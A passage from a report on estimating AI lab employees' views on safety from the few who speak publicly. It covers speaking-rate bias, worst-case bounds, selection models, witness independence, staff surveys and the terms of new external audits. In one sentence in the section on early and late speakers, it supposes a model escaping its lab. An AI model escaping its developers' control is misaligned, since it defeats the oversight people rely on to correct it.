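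Readers also can't tell whether anonymous sources in different stories are the same people. With named signatures, they can compare the 2024 letter with the 2025 court brief and see that four people signed both. If the same 25 insiders spoke anonymously to three newspapers, readers would see 75 sources and could easily mistake them for a mass movement. Reporters could reduce the problem without exposing anyone by saying how many of their sources are current employees, how many hold the view themselves, and how many people they approached disagreed.

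### Who can afford to criticise

Some technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic now warn publicly about AI in general while still employed, but detailed criticism of a lab's own decisions still comes mostly from people who have left. Korbak said while working at OpenAI that he was unhappy with much of what it did, but his specific complaints about outside auditors and monitoring became public only after he had lost his job.

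The named employees in this debate are also an unusual group. Hubinger runs a research area, and the three people OpenAI fired were all experienced safety specialists. Recruiters, salespeople and office staff are missing, though a company of several thousand employs many of them. This is partly because journalists who want a view on superintelligence will quote an alignment researcher before an accountant. But accountants are also less protected if they are fired. A researcher whom another lab would hire next week on the same terms has little to fear from dismissal, while someone with $500,000 in unvested stock and no comparable offer could lose all of it.

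Junior researchers are somewhere in between. They have scarce skills, but they need references and a manager's goodwill, and few have sold enough shares to live on. The vesting cliff adds to the risk for new hires at Anthropic, but no longer does at OpenAI.

Immigration status can matter more than seniority. A foreign worker in the US on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A famous researcher could probably find a sponsor within days, but a new graduate might not. Even the famous researcher may hesitate to speak if a partner's or child's right to stay depends on the same visa. None of the coverage of the 2026 critics breaks them down by visa status, so it is unclear how many visa holders have kept quiet.

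The companies also differ in how much criticism they tolerate. An Anthropic employee who warns that AI may kill everyone is repeating what the company's leaders say, so criticism of Anthropic itself is a harder test of its tolerance, and Hubinger's post met that test only in part. OpenAI tolerated sharper remarks until at least mid-September, but its staff have since had reason to wonder whether it still does.

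Google DeepMind seems to have moved in the opposite direction, or at least not to have kept up. In 2024, the only current employee to sign the "Right to Warn" letter by name worked there. In 2026, its best-known critics spoke after leaving, and a current employee who objected to the nondisparagement clause in its London contracts did so anonymously.

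## How to estimate what the whole staff thinks from those who spoke

A careful reader can learn something about the staff who stayed silent from a lab's resignation letters, interviews and anonymous quotations. The reader should first separate claims that some staff hold a view from claims about how many hold it, because the two need different evidence.

| Claim | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
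| OpenAI tied vested equity to an exit agreement | Existence | A genuine copy of the separation letter |
| A lab skipped a safety test | Existence | Test records, or two people who each saw what happened |
| OpenAI fired three researchers for speaking out | Existence, about a motive | Records of how it treated quiet staff who did the same things |
| Many employees think the strongest models are unsafe to release | Prevalence | A survey of the staff |

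Many statements combine a claim about what happened with a claim about what colleagues thought. If a former engineer writes that managers cancelled a test and that most of the team had lost faith in management, an email might prove the cancellation, but only the rest of the team can confirm the loss of faith. Judging the two claims separately helps, because proof of one can make the other look proven too.

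When an employee says that something happened at the company, a reader can ask whether the employee saw it or only heard about it, whether a document records it, and how the company replied. If the claim is that the company skipped a test, a denial that gives the test's date deserves more weight than an assurance that the company takes safety seriously, because records could show the date to be false.

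### Working backwards from speakers to staff

For prevalence claims, the earlier formula for how unequal speaking rates distort the public record also works in reverse:

odds that an employee is a critic = odds that a speaker is a critic ÷ speaking ratio

In the hypothetical company of 1,000, an outsider sees 10 critical speakers and 4 contented ones, or 2.5 critics for every contented speaker. If critics are five times as likely to speak as contented staff, dividing 2.5 by five gives the ratio among the whole staff, which is 0.5, or one critic for every two contented people.

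| Speaking ratio | Critics among staff | Critics who speak | Contented staff who speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 71% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 20% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 21% | 0.4% |

The same 14 people are therefore compatible with a company in revolt and with one where critics are rare.

Readers can also use the last two columns to judge which row is plausible. A ratio of 50 requires a fifth of critics to speak publicly within a year, which seems high for people with unvested shares. Someone who thinks that between 2% and 10% of critics speak doesn't need the ratio. Ten critical speakers would then imply between 100 and 500 critics, or 10% to 50% of the staff.

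The formula covers only people with a view. If half of the employees have no strong opinion, a result of 20% means that critics are 10% of the whole staff.

Of the 37 prominent leavers discussed earlier, seven were mainly critical and five mainly favourable. If critical leavers were as likely to be heard as favourable ones, a ratio of 1, critics would make up 58% of all leavers with a clear opinion. A ratio of 5 would make them 22%, and a ratio of 10 would make them 12%. The ratio has to include journalists' preference for accusations as well as leavers' willingness to speak, so the lower figures are more believable than 58%.

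The small number of speakers adds further error. Even if an outsider knew that the ratio at the hypothetical company was exactly 10, the 95% confidence interval based on 10 critics among 14 independent speakers would put critics at between 7% and 52% of the staff.

### Bounds that need no assumption

The economist Charles Manski studies what incomplete data can establish without guessing about the missing part. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he recommends starting by assuming nothing about the people whose answers are missing.

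At the hypothetical company, 10 of the 1,000 employees have spoken as critics, so critics make up at least 1% of the staff. Four have said they are contented, so critics make up at most 99.6%. These bounds assume only that the 14 speakers meant what they said. The gap between the bounds, 98.6 percentage points, is the share of employees who said nothing.

Ordinary surveys have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the 2023 NHS survey, 48% of staff responded, and 62% of those felt safe to speak up. If we assume nothing about the other 52%, the share of all staff who felt safe could be anywhere from 30% to 82%.

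Critics of this approach say that such wide ranges are useless. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis in 1954 but later thought it gave values too large to be useful. Manski replies that when a credible range is wide, researchers should admit that they can't conclude as much as they would like. He is surely right in the case of a dozen speakers at a lab. A range of 1% to 99.6% is useless as an estimate of opinion, but it shows that any narrower figure depends on an assumption.

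Outsiders can add assumptions one at a time and see what each contributes.

| Assumption about the speaking ratio | Critics among staff |
|---|---|
| None | 1% to 99.6% |
| Critics speak at least as often as contented staff | 1% to 71% |
| Between 2 and 20 | 11% to 56% |
| Between 5 and 15 | 14% to 33% |
| Exactly 10 | 20% |

Each step down this table adds stronger assumptions, which give sharper answers that people have less reason to believe. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." The assumption in the second row already fails at a company where a nondisparagement clause silences critics more than contented staff. Nobody can currently defend the assumption in the last row for any lab.

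### What could inform the ratio

Other research of this kind has found fairly small ratios. Among Glassdoor reviewers, the least satisfied employees were only about 1.1 times as likely to volunteer as the most satisfied, and a ratio of about 2.2 could explain the error in the worst vaccine survey. But reviewers and survey respondents risk little. At a lab, strong convictions could raise the ratio much higher, while contracts and equity could lower it below 1.

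Changes in the law give some idea of how contracts affect what employees say. California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped employers from using nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements to hide illegal conduct at work. The economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied the effect using millions of Glassdoor reviews. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), the average employer's rating fell by about 6%, mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and the section on a job's disadvantages grew about 8% longer, while the section on its advantages stayed the same length.

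That pattern suggests that the old agreements had mainly suppressed criticism. An earlier version of the study, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), also found a rise in work-related complaints to federal agencies. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after such laws passed, the press published more about the affected companies and its articles became more negative.

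These studies support the expected direction of the contract filter, but they don't give a ratio for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The laws covered only unlawful conduct, and an anonymous review is much less risky than a signed accusation. A lab's clause could easily have a larger effect than an 8% increase in text.

A single good staff survey would be more useful, because outsiders could compare it with that year's speakers. If a survey found that 20% of the hypothetical company's staff were critics, the 10 critical and 4 contented speakers would imply that critics were 10 times as likely to speak as contented staff. If 12 critics and 3 contented staff spoke the next year, and that ratio still held, critics would make up about 29% of staff. But a share sale, a new contract or a controversial firing in between could change the ratio, so outsiders would need a fresh survey fairly often.

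### Weighting by known traits

Pollsters routinely correct unrepresentative samples by weighting, and sometimes this works very well. For *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) polled people through their Xbox consoles before the 2012 US presidential election. Over 45 days, 345,858 people gave about 750,000 interviews. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

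Wang and colleagues sorted respondents by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which gave 176,256 possible combinations. Many combinations contained few people or none, so they used a statistical model to fill the gaps with information from similar groups. They then weighted each group by its share of the electorate in the 2008 exit polls. The day before the 2012 election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Their average error across the 50 states and Washington, DC, was 2.5 points.

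The vaccine surveys show that weighting can also fail badly. The Xbox poll probably did better because the researchers asked respondents about their party and previous vote. These traits predict a person's next vote so well that, after the researchers adjusted for them, who chose to answer mattered much less.

Nothing comparable is available for a lab's speakers. If outsiders sorted 14 speakers by ten teams, three levels of seniority and three lengths of service, at least 76 of the 90 groups would be empty. Outsiders also don't know how many employees belong to each group. And none of these traits predicts an employee's opinion of the company as well as a past vote predicts the next one.

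The closest substitute might be whether someone signed an earlier public statement. Suppose that 13% of the hypothetical company's staff signed one. Of the 14 speakers, ten had signed (eight critics and two contented staff) and four had not (two of each). Weighting signers and non-signers by their shares of the staff cuts the estimated share of critics from 71% to 54%. But four speakers then represent 87% of the company, and if one of the two contented non-signers were a critic instead, the estimate would be 76%. "Pacing the Frontier" would work poorly for this, because Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei both signed it.

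### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a correction for cases where the outcome affects who is missing. The method estimates two equations together, one for who takes part and one for the outcome, and allows their unexplained parts to be related. To work reliably, it needs a variable that affects whether people take part but not the outcome.

In HIV surveys, people who know or suspect that they have HIV may refuse a blood test, so the people tested may be less likely to have HIV than the whole population. Some interviewers are better than others at persuading people to take the test, which makes the choice of interviewer a good candidate for a variable that affects who is tested but not who is infected.

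Suppose two interviewers visit similar groups of 100 people and ask them to take a test for an infection. One persuades everyone to take it and finds ten infections. The other persuades 60 people and finds three. If the groups are alike, about seven of the 40 who refused are infected, a much higher rate than among those who agreed.

*Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* (Palma, Marra and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to surveys covering 142,706 people in seven African countries. Consent rates varied by interviewer, from 60% to 100%. For Tanzanian men, ordinary weighting gave an HIV prevalence of 3.8%, while the selection model gave 7.9%. For Ugandan men, the selection model gave 4.7%, the same as the uncorrected figure.

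Interviewers who obtained more consent found significantly more HIV in three of the countries but not in Tanzania, so the model's other assumptions may be responsible for much of the difference in the Tanzanian result. Palma and colleagues also calculated bounds like Manski's, which ran from 2.7% to 20.1% for Tanzanian men. These are far narrower than the hypothetical company's bounds because 84% of the men took the test.

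It is hard to find anything at a lab that, like the interviewer's charm, affects whether people speak but not what they think. A vesting date affects whether someone is free to speak, but it depends on when they joined, and people who joined in different years may hold different opinions. Visa status affects how serious losing a job would be, but it also depends on nationality and career, which may be related to opinions too. Living near a technology journalist might make someone more likely to give an interview without changing their view of the company. But this would affect few people, and a lab's London staff may differ from its San Francisco staff for many other reasons.

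Researchers running their own survey can randomly choose whom to give an extra reason to respond. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) gives the example of pollsters who offered $30 to randomly chosen adults in Wisconsin. The offer makes people more likely to answer but shouldn't change their politics. In a 2019 national survey, Bailey's version of this approach put support for Donald Trump in the Midwest 10 percentage points higher than ordinary weighting did.

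### Early and late speakers

Outsiders could also compare early speakers with late ones, as BST did with the responses to its NASA survey. If late speakers at a lab were less critical than early ones, employees who never spoke might be less critical still.

The problem is that survey respondents receive the same questionnaire at about the same time, while a lab's speakers respond to different events. Someone who criticises OpenAI after a model escapes may have been content when colleagues spoke a year earlier. A former employee may also have waited for a share sale, more because of money than a lack of strong feeling.

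Small numbers are a problem here too. Suppose that six of the first seven speakers at the hypothetical company are critics, and four of the last seven are. The share of critics falls from 86% to 57%, but if the 14 people had spoken in random order, the first seven would have included at least six critics about 28% of the time.

### Can a release from a nondisparagement clause serve as an experiment?

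When a company releases people from a nondisparagement clause, they become freer to speak, but their opinions stay the same at first. This looks like the kind of event that Heckman's method needs, and OpenAI released people from such clauses in May 2024.

Bailey's method requires that whatever encourages people to respond affect them in the same way regardless of their opinion, but a release affects critics far more than contented staff. Bailey warns that a survey incentive that attracted only Joe Biden's supporters could make the model overestimate his support, perhaps leaving it less accurate than ordinary weighting.

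At the hypothetical company, dropping the clause raised the number of critics who spoke publicly from one to ten a year, while the number of contented staff who spoke stayed at four. These figures are equally consistent with 200 critics on staff, whose speaking rate would have risen from 0.5% to 5%, and with 500, whose rate would have risen from 0.2% to 2%.

Releasing former staff from the clause can still show how strongly it suppressed criticism. In both stories, the critics' speaking rate rose tenfold, so the speaking ratio did too if nothing else changed. This can help interpret the silence of former staff at another lab with a similar clause, but it doesn't reveal how many critics either lab has.

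At OpenAI, resignations and anger over the agreement made it hard to isolate the effect of releasing employees from it. A better test would compare the released employees with similar people whom OpenAI had not released. The only known candidates are those with mutual agreements, but they were mostly senior, so the comparison wouldn't be fair.

Google DeepMind's gradual change of contracts looks more promising, because people hired shortly before and after the new wording should have similar opinions but different rights. However, probably too few of them would speak to compare the two groups, whereas the studies of state laws had millions of reviews. If 50 people joined in the month before the change and 50 in the month after, and 1% of them speak publicly in a given year, an outsider would expect only one speaker that year from both groups combined.

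### Ten speakers or one witness?

Ten critics who work on the same team under one manager provide less evidence about what the whole staff thinks than ten people scattered across the company. By a standard formula from survey research, if the correlation between two teammates' opinions is c, then n people from one team provide about as much evidence as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c) independent people.

If the correlation between teammates' views is 0.3, ten teammates count as about 2.7 independent people. If it is 0.5, they count as 1.8, and even a thousand teammates would count as fewer than two. This reduction comes on top of the bias from unequal speaking rates, because it would apply even if the team and its members had been chosen at random.

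When several employees say that something happened, the strength of the evidence depends on where each of them got the information. Suppose each witness is four times as likely to report a skipped safety test if the test was skipped as if it wasn't. Reports from three witnesses who checked the records separately multiply the odds that the test was skipped by 64. If two of the witnesses are repeating what the third told them, the three reports together multiply the odds by only 4.

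Mira Murati supplied many of the examples in Ilya Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman, so a reader who counted Sutskever and Murati as two separate witnesses to those incidents would be counting Murati twice.

Outsiders can look for signs that speakers' accounts are not independent. Speakers may come from the same team, use the same unusual phrases, or speak out in the same week, after one of them has posted. These signs don't prove that the speakers are wrong or that they coordinated, since people who saw the same problem will describe it in similar ways. Details that only one witness could have known are better evidence of separate knowledge than another signature under the same text.

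An employee who speaks in response to a colleague can still add some information. Evan Hubinger endorsed Coxon's view of the danger from AI but defended Anthropic's conduct. Someone who was just following a friend would be less likely to disagree about something so important.

### Statements against interest

People have reasons to say some things whether or not they are true, so it helps to ask how likely a speaker would be to make a statement if it were false. A recruiter might well call the company a wonderful place to work even if it weren't. A critic has less reason to say the company handled something well if they don't believe it.

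Jacob Hilton played down what OpenAI's exit agreements prohibited, which suited someone with a financial interest in the company. Hilton also called their wide use highly inappropriate, a criticism that did not serve that interest. Hilton may be right on both points, but the criticism deserves more weight on Hilton's word alone, while the claim about what the agreements prohibited needs support from the contract's wording.

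A speaker's interests are easy to misread, and even a sincere speaker can be wrong. A researcher who gives up shares to criticise a lab may be about to found a competitor, or may value a reputation for courage more than the money.

Agreement between opponents can establish many of the facts in a dispute. Former employees and OpenAI both said that its exit paperwork had contained nondisparagement terms, and DeepMind staff and Google both treat the London clause as real. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 agree with the company that its stated reasons concerned the handling of information, but they disagree about whether those were the real reasons. A reader can therefore accept that OpenAI gave those reasons and leave its motive open.

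The two sides must have opposed interests on the point in question. A lab that wants to impress investors and a campaigner who wants to alarm legislators may both gain from describing an unreleased model as extraordinarily powerful. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and test results or a new mathematical proof would be more convincing.

### Evidence that would do better

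#### Surveys by outsiders

A confidential survey of randomly chosen employees would answer most questions about how common a view is among staff. The lab would give its full staff list to an outside organisation, which would choose whom to ask, keep the individual answers, and publish the questions, results and response rate. At a company of 5,300 people, a random sample of 400 would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if everyone answered.

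Not everyone would answer. If 70% did and 20% of those were critics, Manski's bounds for the 400 people would run from 14% to 44%. That range is wide, but much narrower than 1% to 99.6%. Dominitz and Manski argue in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) that election polls should report a "total margin of error" that covers nonresponse as well as random sampling error. A survey of lab staff should report one too. Researchers could also offer a larger payment to a randomly chosen half of the sample, as in Bailey's example, to test whether reluctant people hold different views.

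A sample of 400 would include only about four members of a 50-person safety team, so the survey should invite the whole team and report its answers separately. Members of such a small team would reasonably worry that managers could work out who said what. One solution is to have each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether an individual "yes" came from the coin, but if 60% of a large group say yes, the true figure is about 20%. In this case the method makes the margin of error about two and a half times as wide, so it suits a whole company better than a team of 50.

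The choice of questions also matters. Employees can answer "Have you kept a safety concern to yourself in the past year?" by recalling what they did, but their answers to "Is this company responsible?" mix experience with loyalty and guesswork, particularly if they have never seen a safety test.

#### Exit interviews

Many companies already interview people who leave, but someone who wants a good reference has reason to be polite. An independent interviewer could ask everyone who leaves the same questions and publish only the totals. If 300 people left in a year, 240 took part and 60 of those were critical, critics would make up between 20% and 40% of leavers, depending on the views of the 60 who did not take part. Outsiders cannot currently make such an estimate for any frontier lab.

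Interviews with former employees would work best if the company agreed in writing to waive its confidentiality terms for the interviews. Interviewing the same people a year later, when some had sold their shares, would show whether money had affected their first answers. Former employees differ from those who stay, so the interviews would complement a staff survey but couldn't replace it.

#### Auditors' interviews

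An auditor can ask an evaluator whether the lab skipped a test and then look up the test records. Interviews combined with access to documents are therefore the best way to check claims that something exists or happened when a confidentiality clause keeps those claims from the public.

Auditors can use interviews to estimate how common an experience is among all staff if they choose people at random and count the answers. If 7 of 40 randomly chosen evaluators, out of 300, had seen the lab skip a required test, the figure for all 300 would probably lie between about 7% and 29%. Boeing's expert panel interviewed far more people, but its statement that "some" feared retaliation can't be turned into a percentage. Some Boeing interviewees also reported that company lawyers had briefed them, which a lab's auditors should try to prevent.

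### Do the new audits require any of this?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, following a voluntary accord in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to form internal safety teams by the same date, set minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The list of deadlines includes no staff survey or employee interviews, and no date by which the auditors must finish.

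An auditor could still choose to interview staff, or a company could invite it to. But a promise to hire an auditor leaves almost all the terms that matter here undecided, including whom the auditor may speak to and whether the results will be public.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028, a requirement that neither California nor New York has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work but doesn't mention interviews or surveys.

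Auditors will probably talk to some employees anyway. The law requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and asking people questions is a normal part of an audit. They must also assess whether the company has given real power to the senior staff responsible for its internal controls, which would be difficult from documents alone. But they could meet that requirement through a few conversations with managers the company picked.

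The required audit also covers only the section of the law about a company's safety framework and related disclosures. The anonymous channel for employees' concerns is in a different section, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether staff know about it or trust it. The company must share the reports it receives with its officers and directors every quarter, but it doesn't have to publish even the number of reports.

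The company chooses and pays the auditor, although neither can have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish the audit report, but can remove trade secrets and some security information. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The company could therefore remove an auditor's findings about staff from the public copy if it could argue that they revealed something sensitive.

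Each report must describe the audit's methodology and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, so outsiders should be able to tell from the first reports whether the auditor interviewed employees. If so, readers should check how many people the auditor approached, how many agreed to talk, and who chose them.
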